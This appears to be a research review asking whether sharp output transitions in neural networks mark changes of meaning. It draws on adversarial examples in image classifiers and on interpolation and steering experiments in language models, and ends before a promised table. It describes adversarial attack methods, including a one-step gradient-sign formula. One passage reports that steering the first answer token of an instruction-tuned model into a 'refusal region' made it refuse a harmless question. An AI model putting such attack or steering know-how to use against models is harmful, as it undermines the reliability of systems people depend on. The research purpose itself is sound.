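# Adversarial examples as evidence that sharp output transitions need not mark semantic boundaries

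## Plateaus, decision boundaries and the argument from adversarial examples

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that are set during training. It takes a vector (a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) and returns another vector, such as one score for each possible label. In a language model, a program first converts text into numbers, and the network then returns one score for each word or piece of a word that could come next. Between input and output, each layer of the network computes further vectors, called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these represent.

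Researchers can look for sharp output transitions by moving an input or an activation in small steps and recording the output at each step. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) did this inside language models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They found regions in which the output hardly changes, with abrupt changes between them, and wrote that the regions "appear to correspond to semantic distinctions". If that holds in general, a researcher could locate a model's concepts by finding where its output jumps, without deciding beforehand which concepts to look for.

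Older work on image classifiers gives a reason to doubt that abrupt changes in output mark changes in meaning. Since 2013, researchers have known how to make a classifier switch to a wrong label by altering a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. These altered images, called adversarial examples, seem to change the output abruptly without changing the meaning. How much they count against the claim depends on how strongly one states it and how one defines "abrupt" and "meaning".

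### Flat regions, steps and boundaries

A vector of n numbers is a point in n-dimensional space, and changing the vector moves the point. Distances below are straight-line distances (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) unless otherwise noted.

A *plateau* is a region of input or activation space in which the model's output barely changes. A *sharp transition* is a short stretch of a path over which the output changes by a large amount. Neither has a natural threshold, so the researcher has to choose what counts as "barely" and "short". Researchers usually look for both by interpolating from one input or activation to another in small steps and plotting the output. A curve that is flat, changes steeply, and is then flat again shows two plateaus with a sharp transition between them. *Activation plateaus*, a report from a 2025 research fellowship, calls the steep stretch a "boundary",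 which is easy to confuse with the older term "decision boundary".

A *decision boundary* is the set of points at which the top-ranked output changes from one option to another. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) define it for labels i and j as the set of inputs x where the two scores are equal, f_i(x) = f_j(x). With more than two labels, the top-ranked output can change at a tie only if the tied scores are also the highest.

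Crossing a decision boundary and passing through a sharp transition are different events. Suppose the top label leads some other label by a gap m, and the two scores tie after a move of distance d. The gap's average slope along that path is m/d, and the slope is at least that steep somewhere on it. If the probabilities start at 0.51 and 0.49 and tie after a distance of 1, the average slope is only 0.02, so the output can reach the boundary gradually. A drop from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40 over a very small distance is a sharp transition, but the top label stays the same. The slope can also vary along the path. If the gap stays constant for the first nine tenths, its average slope over the last tenth is 10m/d.

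*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs with "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". For an input x with a correct label, an adversarial example is x + δ, where the change δ is no larger than some limit ε and the top label for x + δ is wrong. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 of the brightness range for each pixel. Much of the argument below depends on the difference between worst-case perturbations, found by searching for the most damaging direction, and random perturbations, whose direction is drawn by chance.

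Most possible arrays of pixels look like static, and researchers commonly assume that natural inputs lie on or near a *data manifold*, a set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. In scans of handwritten characters, for instance, some background pixels never vary, so brightening one of them moves the image in an off-manifold direction. For activations, the manifold consists of the vectors that natural inputs produce.

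### What counts as a semantic boundary

In the plainest sense, a semantic boundary lies where people would change the label. An altered image is adversarial by this standard if the model changes its label but people would not. Researchers seldom ask people about each altered image, and instead rely on the limit ε to keep the change too small to affect how people would label it.

A second sense relies on statistics instead of human judgment and places the boundary where the most probable label under the data distribution changes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, use this definition to decide when an altered image on the manifold still has its old label. The definition is exact, but it doesn't cover images with zero probability under the distribution. For example, if a corner is always black in the distribution, a character with a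 bright dot in that corner has zero probability, so no label is the most probable one.

The boundary can also belong to the model's own category. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of inputs that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, they estimate that this set spans about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class span about 10 by the same measure. The network's "cat" category therefore includes a vast number of images that look like noise to people, so the model's categories can be very different from ours.

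This last sense makes the inference from sharp transitions too easy. If the output defines the category, any large enough change of output marks a change of category by definition, including the changes adversarial examples produce. For a claim about the model's own categories to be more than a definition, it needs evidence besides the output that jumps, such as a change in how the model handles the same input in other tasks. Janiak and colleagues mix two senses. Their remark that dissimilar prompts occupy different regions concerns the meaning people read in a text, whereas their remark that different regions yield different next-word predictions concerns the output. From here on, "semantic boundary" means a change in the meaning or correct label of the input, unless the text refers to the model's own categories.

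### The inference at three strengths

The step from "the output jumps here" to "the meaning changes here" can carry more or less weight:

- **The universal claim:** every sharp transition marks a semantic boundary.
- **The natural-input claim:** every sharp transition between natural inputs marks one.
- **The statistical claim:** sharp transitions are likelier where meaning changes than where it does not.

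A method that infers a concept from every jump it finds needs the universal claim, though the interpretability papers themselves are more careful. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) made an earlier, related claim that was stronger than its evidence, that "polytope boundaries reflect semantic boundaries". A polytope here is a region of activation space within which the network computes one fixed linear formula, and its boundary is where some unit switches on or off. In an image classifier, the paper found more of these boundaries per unit of distance between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was absent in an untrained network, but it was small, and crossing a polytope boundary need not change the output much. The result therefore supports only a claim similar to the statistical one.

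The natural-input claim is ambiguous, because "between natural inputs" may mean that only the two endpoints are natural or that the whole path is. A straight line between two photographs passes through blends of the two, which are not natural photographs. The path in an interpolation experiment can therefore start and end on the data manifold but lie mostly off it.

We can't tell from the statistical claim alone how likely a given sharp transition is to mark a change of meaning, because that also depends on how common such changes are. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 90% of paths with a change of meaning show a sharp transition, compared with 30% of other paths. The claim is then true however common changes of meaning are. But if half of all paths involve a change of meaning, a sharp transition marks one 75% of the time, and if only a tenth do, the figure is 25%.

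### The argument from adversarial examples

1. For a great many natural inputs there is another input, a very small distance away, to which the network gives a different top label.
2. The output changes by a large amount over that distance, so the path between the two contains a sharp transition.
3. The correct label is the same all along the path.
4. Some of these paths stay on the data manifold, or connect two natural inputs.
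5. Such paths are common among those on which anyone would want to use the inference.

The argument against the universal claim needs all of premises 1 to 3. Premise 1 alone challenges only the assumption that the network's decision boundary sits where the semantic boundary does. Premise 2 adds that the output transition is sharp, and premise 3 adds that the meaning doesn't change across it. Premise 4 challenges the natural-input claim, and premise 5 challenges the statistical claim.

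The evidence for premise 1 is very strong by the field's standards. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier that Salvatore and colleagues examined labels 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly, but 0% once an attacker may alter each pixel within the usual limit. The slope in premise 2 depends on the gap at the start. If the network was confident about the original image and a near-tie comes soon after, m/d is large, even if the attack stops there, as soon as the label flips. The network is often confident in the wrong label too. In one test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a classifier of handwritten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Those alterations were visible, at a quarter of the brightness range per pixel, but people could still read the digits. Premise 3 is safe if the change is small enough, because every intermediate image is even closer to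 the original. Someone could still argue that the perturbation itself carries some meaning that people overlook.

Adversarial examples are strong evidence against the universal claim, at least for image classifiers and for meaning as people judge it. They don't bear on the other two claims in the same way. An attack searches an enormous space for the single worst direction, and a path that nobody would encounter without searching has almost no weight in a statistical claim about paths between ordinary inputs. Premises 4 and 5 need separate evidence.

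### The reply from the data manifold

Defenders of plateaus can reply that plateaus exist only along the data manifold. Training fixes the network's behaviour on natural inputs but leaves it largely free elsewhere, so a jump in an off-manifold direction is no evidence of how the network divides up natural inputs. On this view, adversarial examples refute only the claim that plateaus extend off the manifold, which there was no reason to expect.

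There is some evidence that networks behave differently near real data than far from it. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, traced closed loops through the input space of a digit classifier, some passing through training images and some far from any data, and measured how strongly the output responded to tiny changes at each point. The response was much weaker near the training images. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found plateaus around activations produced by real text but not around random vectors. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the data manifold almost at a right angle, though they could also construct some that stay on it.

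However, this reply narrows the universal claim to one about natural inputs. It also requires a way to locate the manifold that doesn't depend on the network's output, since otherwise anyone could dismiss an awkward jump as off-manifold after the fact. Finally, it suggests a rival explanation for the jumps that started the discussion. *Activation plateaus* raises the possibility that a steep stretch between two prompts marks the point where the path leaves the training data manifold. The jump would then reflect a gap in the data, whether or not the meaning changes there.

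The phrase "along the manifold" is also ambiguous. Novak and colleagues used a measure that averages over random directions, nearly all of which lead off the manifold. They found that the output is flat *at* natural inputs in typical directions, including off-manifold ones. This is a stronger claim than the one made in the reply, but there can still be a very steep step close by, as a small example shows.

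### A plateau with a boundary next to it

Take a network with one input s and 10,000 further inputs u₁ to u₁₀₀₀₀. Let

g = s + u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀₀₀₀

and let the output be sigmoid(20g), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Read the output as the probability of the label "plus", with "minus" getting the rest. The decision boundary is the set of points where g = 0. In the natural data s is always +1 or −1 and every uᵢ is zero, and people go by the sign of s. The data manifold is then the line on which all the uᵢ are zero (strictly, two points on it), and the network labels every natural input correctly.

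Two paths start at the natural input s = 1. One lowers s to −1 with the u's fixed, and the other keeps s fixed and lowers all 10,000 u's together by the same amount.

| g | Distance moved along s | Distance moved with all uᵢ together | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.999999998 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.99995 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| −0.2 | 1.2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
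| −1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |

Along s the curve is flat, drops from 0.98 to 0.02 within a fifth of the path, and is then flat again. This shape suggests a semantic boundary, and here there is one, since people label the endpoints differently. Along the u's the curve has the same shape, compressed a hundredfold, although nothing that people care about changes. To bring g from 1 to 0, each uᵢ has to fall by only 0.0001, and 10,000 such changes amount to a distance of √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01. The starting gap m between the two probabilities is almost exactly 1 on either path, so the average slope m/d is 1 along s and 100 along the u's.

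Suppose the u's instead move a distance of 0.25 in a random direction, which is 25 times the distance that was enough for a flip. A typical uᵢ changes by about 0.0025, but some go up and others down, so the changes mostly cancel in the sum. The shift in g has a standard deviation of 0.25. A downward shift of one standard deviation gives g = 0.75 and an output of 0.9999997. For the output to fall by 0.02, g must shift downward by about 3.2 standard deviations, and a shift at least that large happens about 6 times in 10,000. A flip takes four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

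The same point is therefore on a broad plateau and very close to a decision boundary. A researcher who tested it with random perturbations would report the plateau, and one who ran an attack would report the boundary. Measuring the slope at the point would also miss the boundary, because the slope there is about 0.000004 in the steepest direction, compared with 500 at the boundary a hundredth of a unit away. The example also shows that the manifold reply is too broad. A random change to the u's leads off the manifold but hardly moves the output, so only a tiny share of the directions off the manifold cause errors.

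The natural-input claim holds for this network, but the universal claim does not. This conclusion assumes that people label inputs by s. A rule based on the sign of g would fit every natural input equally well, and under that rule the flip along the u's would be a real change of label.

This reasoning carries over at least partly to real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic of many small changes to explain adversarial examples, and the gap between random and worst-case directions is general. Fawzi and colleagues proved that, for a linear classifier with n inputs, the distance to a flip in a random direction is typically around √n times the worst-case distance, and that much the same holds when the boundary curves only slightly. With 10,000 inputs, the factor is about 100. An attacker needs little freedom to improve on a random direction. A search restricted to 100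 randomly chosen dimensions out of the 10,000 would find a flip at a distance of about 0.1.

The number of inputs does not fully explain adversarial examples, however. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) objected that in ordinary images the natural signal also grows with the number of pixels. When they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, a linear classifier was no easier to fool. They attributed adversarial examples to directions in which the data hardly vary. Tilting a boundary along such a direction keeps natural inputs on the same sides but can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to them. In the toy network, the boundary is tilted 89.4 degrees from the plane s = 0 with no loss of accuracy.

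Ordinary training can leave nonzero weights on the u's even though no natural input uses them. Training adjusts a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so a weight on an input that is always zero keeps its random starting value. These values have mixed signs, so the worst-case change has to follow the signs. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) showed that training a small network on data confined to a flat subspace leaves a large slope at right angles to it. A penalty on large weights would shrink the leftover weights, and Tanay and Griffin did find the strongest adversarial examples where that penalty was weak.

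Real classifiers differ from the toy model in two ways. First, they are not linear along the path to an adversarial example. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the attack direction crosses many more linear pieces than a random direction does. Second, the toy model has a single dangerous direction, the common movement of all the u's, and changes to the u's that exclude this movement have no effect on the output. In real classifiers, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found the boundary close to ordinary images in dozens of mutually perpendicular directions.

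## Step-shaped output changes between prompts in language models

The best evidence that sharp transitions mark differences in meaning comes from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps one vector for each token's position. Each layer updates these vectors by adding its output to them, and the updated vector at a position is called the *residual stream*. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the score of each possible next token.

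### From one last word to another

Janiak and colleagues interpolated inside five models: Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers), and OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. They ran two prompts, p_A and p_B, and recorded the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, which gave them two vectors, A and B. Then they ran p_A again, replaced A with A + α(B − A), and let the remaining layers finish the computation. At α = 0 this is the original run, and at α = 1 the last position holds B in place of A. For 50 evenly spaced values of α they computed

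d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

where F is the final layer's vector at the last position, given the earlier tokens of p_A, and the double bars mean straight-line length. Their plots divide d(α) by d(1), so every curve begins at 0 and ends at 1.

The researchers wrote three pairs of dissimilar prompts (D) and three pairs of similar prompts (S). The prompts in each pair differ only in the last word.

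| Pair | Shared beginning | Last word of p_A / p_B |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | The house at the end of the street was | very / in |
| D2 | He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had |
| D3 | And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him |
| S1 | She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust |
| S2 | In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in |
| S3 | The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular |

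In Qwen2-0.5B, the curves for the dissimilar pairs are flat, jump, and then flatten again, while those for the similar pairs are nearly straight. The predictions also jump. For D1, the model's top next token is "quiet" after "very" and "a" after "in", and the gap between the scores of two such tokens follows much the same step as d(α). Janiak and colleagues conclude that the dissimilar prompts occupy different stable regions and that the similar ones probably share a region. They were more cautious in a workshop abstract on the same work, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), where they wrote only that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions".

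The dissimilar pairs hardly differ in topic. Both D1 prompts are about the same house, and both D2 prompts are about the same man and his watch. The last word mostly changes what kind of word can follow. An adjective fits after "very" but seldom after "in", and "call her" can continue with "mom" while "call him" is already complete (the model's top prediction there is a full stop). The similar pairs, by contrast, replace a word with another of the same grammatical class. Six pairs built this way can't separate an effect of meaning from an effect of grammar. A defender could answer that the correct label for a next-word predictor is the right continuation, which does change between "very" and "in". That seems fair, but it makes the regions classes of expected continuation, which is narrower than the meaning of a text.

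A straight curve alone also doesn't establish that two prompts share a stable region. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so d(α)/d(1) stays close to α whether the starting point is on a plateau or a slope. Untrained models, which have no stable regions, also give nearly straight curves, even between unrelated prompts. The size of d(1) would help most in distinguishing these cases, but dividing by it removes that information. If two prompts lie on one plateau, d(1) should be small compared with its value for pairs that cross a step, whereas it need not be small if the output changes steadily between them.

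### Random pairs, model size and training

To go beyond hand-written examples, Janiak and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from a collection of English books. They measured sharpness by the steepest slope of each relative curve. Each curve rises by 1 as α rises by 1, so its steepest slope is at least 1, and a straight line has a slope of exactly 1. The median steepest slope increased with model size in both families. It also increased during training, and the smaller OLMo model stopped sharpening earlier than the larger one. When they replaced the vector after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curves were smoother but still jumped around the middle.

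They also coloured flat slices through the residual stream of OLMo-7B. Three prompts define each slice, and each point on it gets a mix of red, green and blue according to how close its output is to each of the three original outputs. Before training, the colours blend smoothly. At 50 billion tokens of training and beyond, patches of solid colour appear and the borders between them sharpen, and in a few slices an existing patch seems to split. This is good evidence that training produces the steps, since the same architecture with random weights doesn't have them. The random pairs are only limited evidence about what training has put on the two sides of a step.

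Janiak and colleagues compare the flattest and steepest pairs in Qwen2-0.5B as quantitative evidence for the link with semantic similarity. Pairs with a steepest slope below 1.2 consistently had the same last token, and pairs with one above 10 had different last tokens. But the texts in the flat pairs are not similar. One pair joins a passage ending in "Jockey to the" with another ending in "barely paid the". After a single layer, the vector at the last position probably still depends mostly on the token there, so two prompts that end in "the" give nearly the same A and B. The path between them is then short, which makes the curve straight whatever the texts are about. In more than half of the printed steep pairs, one prompt ends in a line break. What can follow a line break is very different from what can follow a word in mid-sentence, so these pairs again differ in the form of the continuation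 as well as in meaning.

The method changes only the last position, so the later layers still attend to the earlier tokens of p_A. This is not a problem for D1 to S3, because the two prompts share all their earlier tokens and the run at α = 1 is exactly the run on p_B. For two passages from different books, the run at α = 1 combines the context of one with the last-token vector of the other, which no ordinary text would produce. Little of p_B's meaning enters the comparison except through its last word. The 1,000 random pairs therefore support the claim that steps are common and that they sharpen, but they are only weak evidence about whether the steps fall between meanings.

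The same researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, Google's family of open models. In the larger Qwen2 models, the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs was weaker. They suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts. That could be right, since mist and dust are different things. But if a step between near-synonyms counts as a finer distinction of meaning, it is hard to see which step could count against the semantic reading. Testing that reading would require specifying beforehand which near-synonyms a capable model should separate.

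### How layers turn a gentle bend into a step

The 2025 fellowship project on activation plateaus looked for their mechanism in GPT-2 Large, an older model with 36 layers, by recording the vector after every layer. The plateaus formed gradually, with each layer making the flat parts of the curve flatter and the transition between them steeper. The sharpness of the curve depended mostly on the number of layers between the interpolation and the recording, though early layers sharpened it somewhat more than late ones.

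They then froze one kind of block at a time by fixing its output, at every layer, to its average over all the interpolation steps, so that any remaining variation had to come from the other kind of block. Freezing the attention blocks changed the curves little, but freezing the MLP blocks removed the plateaus completely. A variant of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation (an operation that rescales the vector before each block) gave almost the same curves as the original, so the plateaus don't depend on that operation either.

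Finally, they measured how strongly each MLP block's output responds to small changes in its input. At every layer, this sensitivity peaked at the steep part of the path. Sensitivities roughly multiply from one layer to the next, so moderate peaks in the same place combine into a very steep one.

A small calculation shows how quickly repeated layers can sharpen a gradual change. Let x be the position between two endpoints, from 0 to 1, and let every layer move it to 3x² − 2x³, a gentle S-shaped curve with a maximum slope of 1.5. Over five layers, a point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, and one that starts at 0.6 ends up at 0.97. The middle fifth of the path accounts for 30% of the total change after one layer and 94% after five. The slope at the centre is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, after five layers, and about 58 after ten.

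Depth can therefore turn a bend that nobody would call a boundary into a step. This complicates the comparison between model sizes, because OLMo-7B has 32 layers and OLMo-1B only 16. Depth can't fully explain the sharpening, because Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B both have 28 layers, and training sharpens a model's curves without changing its depth. But steepness is still poor evidence of how important a distinction is to the model, since extra layers alone might make a step ten times steeper.

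The account also leaves open why the bend lies where it does. One possibility is that the layers correct for noise by moving each vector towards the nearest ordinary activation. Many interpretability researchers assume that a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), so that every active feature interferes slightly with others. A network can limit the effect of this interference by suppressing weak features. Suppose that A and B contain different features and that the network suppresses any feature below about half its usual strength. On the way from A to B, the features of B grow in proportion to α and those of A shrink in proportion to 1 − α. The output therefore stays close to that of A until roughly the midpoint and is close to that of B afterwards. This explanation predicts a step near the midpoint between almost any two sufficiently different activations,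 even if there was no category boundary there before the researcher chose the endpoints.

### Polytope boundaries within and between image classes

The older claim that polytope boundaries follow meaning is based on measurements by Black and colleagues in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each pair of images, they counted the units that were on for one and off for the other, then divided by the distance between the two activations. They had to divide because images of different classes lie further apart, and greater distance by itself adds boundaries.

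Black and colleagues report a t-value of 14.7, with about 1,873 degrees of freedom, for the small difference in boundary density between same-class and different-class pairs of images. The p-value, about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶, rules out chance but doesn't measure how well density separates the two groups. If the densities follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the reported figures imply that a random different-class pair has denser boundaries than a random same-class pair 60% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The gap was wider in layers closer to the output, which fits the idea that early layers handle edges and textures that images of one class needn't share. Black and colleagues describe the link between density and changes of class along interpolation paths between images as "relatively weak".

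If dense boundaries mark where meaning changes, scaling an activation up or down should change the predicted class where boundaries are dense, but this second prediction did worse than the first. Black and colleagues found the densest stretch about halfway between the activation and zero in every direction they tried, including random noise directions, so it can't reflect anything particular to the image. When they scaled activations up, the class changed many times in regions with few boundaries. They suggest that a large vector can move far even when the network's formula changes only slightly.

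In language models, polytope boundaries far outnumber output steps. Janiak and colleagues counted the gates (on-off units in the MLP blocks) whose sign differed between the two ends of a path in Qwen2-0.5B. Hundreds or thousands had flipped in the last layer alone, over paths on which the output typically took one step, so crossing a single polytope boundary is far too small a change to mark a concept. The density of these boundaries may still be informative, since the fellowship project saw a medium-sized rise in switching units at the steep part of the path in GPT-2 Large, and no such rise for a pair of prompts without a plateau. Black and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples work by crossing unusually many polytope boundaries, but left the question open.

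### What the choice of endpoints settles in advance

An interpolation experiment of this kind starts with two natural prompts, usually ones with different predictions. When the predictions differ, the output has to change somewhere between the prompts in any model, whatever the cause, so only the sharpness and location of the change are informative. The sharpness depends partly on depth, as the calculation above showed. A simple pull towards the nearest activation would also put the change near the middle. Heimersheim, who co-wrote the stable-regions paper, mentioned in a 2024 list of open problems that ordinary activations mostly seemed to cluster in the centres of plateaus. This observation is anecdotal, but it fits a plateau around each cluster of activations at least as well as it fits a border between meanings.

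The choice of endpoints also makes the natural-input claim look better than the data warrant. If every pair in a sample differs in meaning, then every transition, sharp or gradual, lies between prompts of different meaning, and a success rate of 100% follows from how the researcher chose the pairs. The statistical claim needs a comparison with many same-meaning pairs that are about as far apart in activation space as the others, because short paths tend to look straight. The three similar pairs are a very small start on this comparison, and nobody matched them for distance.

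Adversarial examples can't appear in such a sample, because the path always ends at another prompt's activation. A line also tests only one direction in a residual stream that has 896 dimensions in Qwen2-0.5B and 4,096 in OLMo-7B, and the coloured slices add only one more. As in the toy network, the plateau between two natural inputs can be long even when there is a much nearer step in another direction, which only a search for worst-case changes would find.

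### Languages, concepts and weekdays in newer models

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) confirmed that steps between natural activations are widespread. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, moving from one activation to another along a circle centered on zero, which keeps the vector's length constant, and measuring how fast the resulting activation changed a few layers later. Between natural activations they found a barrier where it changed quickly, with slower stretches around the natural activations themselves. Artificial vectors with matching statistics mostly shared one slow stretch.

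The height of the barrier distinguished natural pairs from artificial ones with a score of 0.938 or more in every model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pairs without a barrier counted as zero, so at least 87% of the natural pairs must have had one. This strongly supports the existence of steps, but it is much less informative about meaning, because a barrier that appears between nearly all random pairs reveals little about any one of them. Testing pairs of very similar activations, such as those of the same token in slightly different contexts, would help. Finlayson and colleagues leave these pairs to future work and expect the geometry there to be more complicated.

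The experiments with languages come closer to a proper test. They averaged Llama's activations over Wikipedia text in English, Chinese and Greek, and used the differences between the averages as directions. Each language's activations occupied a separate region along these directions, and the English region was the largest. Moving from the English region towards the Chinese one also changed the script of the top-ranked next token, at about the barrier. People can check a text's language without looking at the model's internals, so this is a real match between a step and a human category.

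Finlayson and colleagues also used the match for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. They chose the vector's strength separately for each token to reach the slowest part of the Chinese region. On English web text from outside Wikipedia, this reduced the share of top-ranked tokens that were still not Chinese from 8.2% with the best fixed strength to 6.6%, and raised the Chinese share from 74.8% to 77.9%. The rest were tokens such as punctuation that belong to no one language. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found a similar pair of regions for complying with a request and refusing it. Moving only the first token of the answer into the refusal region made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

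These results show that some differences people care about coincide with steps. But the researchers chose directions that separate known categories and then looked for steps along them, so the results can't show how many steps coincide with no such difference.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared directions that carry a concept with directions that don't. They found plateaus in their main model, Gemma-2-9B, so the earlier exception doesn't hold for the whole Gemma family under every method. They built concept directions from sets of at least 30 matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then turned an activation towards one direction, or towards a mixture of two, and recorded the angle at which the response reached a threshold. To set the threshold, they took the maximum response to each of the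 two directions alone and halved the smaller one.

If the model responds only to the overall size of a change, after allowing for its sensitivity to each direction, the angles for the mixtures trace an ellipse. The curve bulges outwards if the model is especially sensitive to the concepts themselves, because the mixtures then need larger angles. An exponent p describes the bulge, with p = 2 for an ellipse. The median p was 2.30 for concept directions and about 2 for both random directions and differences between randomly paired activations. The result held in five other models.

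With an exponent of p, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either direction alone to reach the edge of the plateau. For p = 2.3, that is about 5% further. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is probably larger, since their directions only approximate the model's own features. In a small artificial network with known features, they measured exponents of 3 to 3.4, which correspond to 12% to 15%. The effect appears with concept directions but not with the controls, so the edge of a plateau does depend on concepts. However, the effect is small, and it concerns how far the plateau extends in a direction, not whether the meaning of the text changes at the edge. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim add that plateaus might instead reflect a mechanism that returns small off-manifold changes to the manifold.

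Straight lines between prompts may leave the manifold as well. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared two paths between the same endpoints in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all questions with the same correct answer. The seven averages lie on a loop in the order of the week, and a smooth curve through them estimates the manifold. This estimate doesn't depend on where the model's output jumps, because it comes from natural activations grouped by correct answer.

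Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day. The same contrast appeared for months, letters and ages. The straight paths were on average 2.8 times worse on a measure of how far the outputs strayed from those the model gives without intervention.

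Both paths connect Monday and Thursday, so the difference in meaning between the two days can't by itself explain the jump on the straight path. Part of the jump comes from crossing a region where ordinary activations don't lie. On the curved path, the correct day changes several times without a comparable jump, which shows that a semantic boundary need not come with a sharp transition. The curved path may look so smooth because few layers remain after layer 28 to sharpen the output, but the output still jumps on the straight path, where the same few layers remain.

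## How close the decision boundary lies to ordinary images

Researchers have found that image classifiers have a decision boundary very close to almost every image tried. They searched for the nearest boundary in any direction, whereas interpolation experiments follow a line chosen in advance.

### From rare pockets to broad regions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the shortest change r that would make a network give x + r the label l while keeping every pixel within its valid range. Solving this optimisation problem exactly is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised the network's loss for label l plus a penalty on the length of r. This produced an adversarial example for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In AlexNet, a classifier of photographs, the root-mean-square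 change per pixel value averaged 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise caused far fewer errors than adversarial changes. In two small classifiers of handwritten digits, the adversarial changes averaged 0.058 and 0.065 by the same measure, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% and 4.3% of the images. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the digits hard for people to read, but it still left about half of the labels correct.

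Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability, scattered through the input space like the rational numbers among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin illustrated the analogy with a classifier that identifies the sign of every number correctly unless the number is rational. A number drawn at random is practically never rational, so the classifier passes any test on randomly drawn numbers, yet there is an error arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin objected that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule. The analogy also can't literally hold for a network with continuous scores. If a wrong label has the highest score by some margin at one point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point, whereas every interval around a rational number contains irrational numbers.

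Goodfellow and colleagues blamed nearly linear behaviour instead, and derived an attack that needs only one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here J is the loss, which grows as the probability of the correct label y falls, and ∇ₓJ lists how fast J rises with each pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves up or down by ε. If the loss were linear in the pixels, no other change of at most ε per pixel would raise it more. On preprocessed CIFAR-10 images, one network misclassified 87.15% of images after a step of about a fifth of the pixels' standard deviation, and it assigned the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

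Adversarial examples appear to fill broad regions, since isolated pockets would be hard to hit with one crude step. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the perturbation size ε for an image of a 4, they also found that the wrong labels held over wide, unbroken ranges. Different models tended to make the same mistakes. On adversarial examples that misled both a deep network and a simple linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* showed that real networks are not exactly linear along the attack direction, but their errors can still fill broad regions.

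### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues measured how many directions lead to a nearby boundary. They chose 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that their networks labelled correctly. For each image they searched for the shortest change that produced a wrong label. They then repeated the search, requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until they had 50 directions. The search is approximate, so the boundary could be closer than the distances they measured.

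They compared two copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. One had ordinary training, and the other had adversarial training, a defence that mixes adversarial examples into the training data. The table gives their reported accuracy after a change of a given length along the first and tenth directions.

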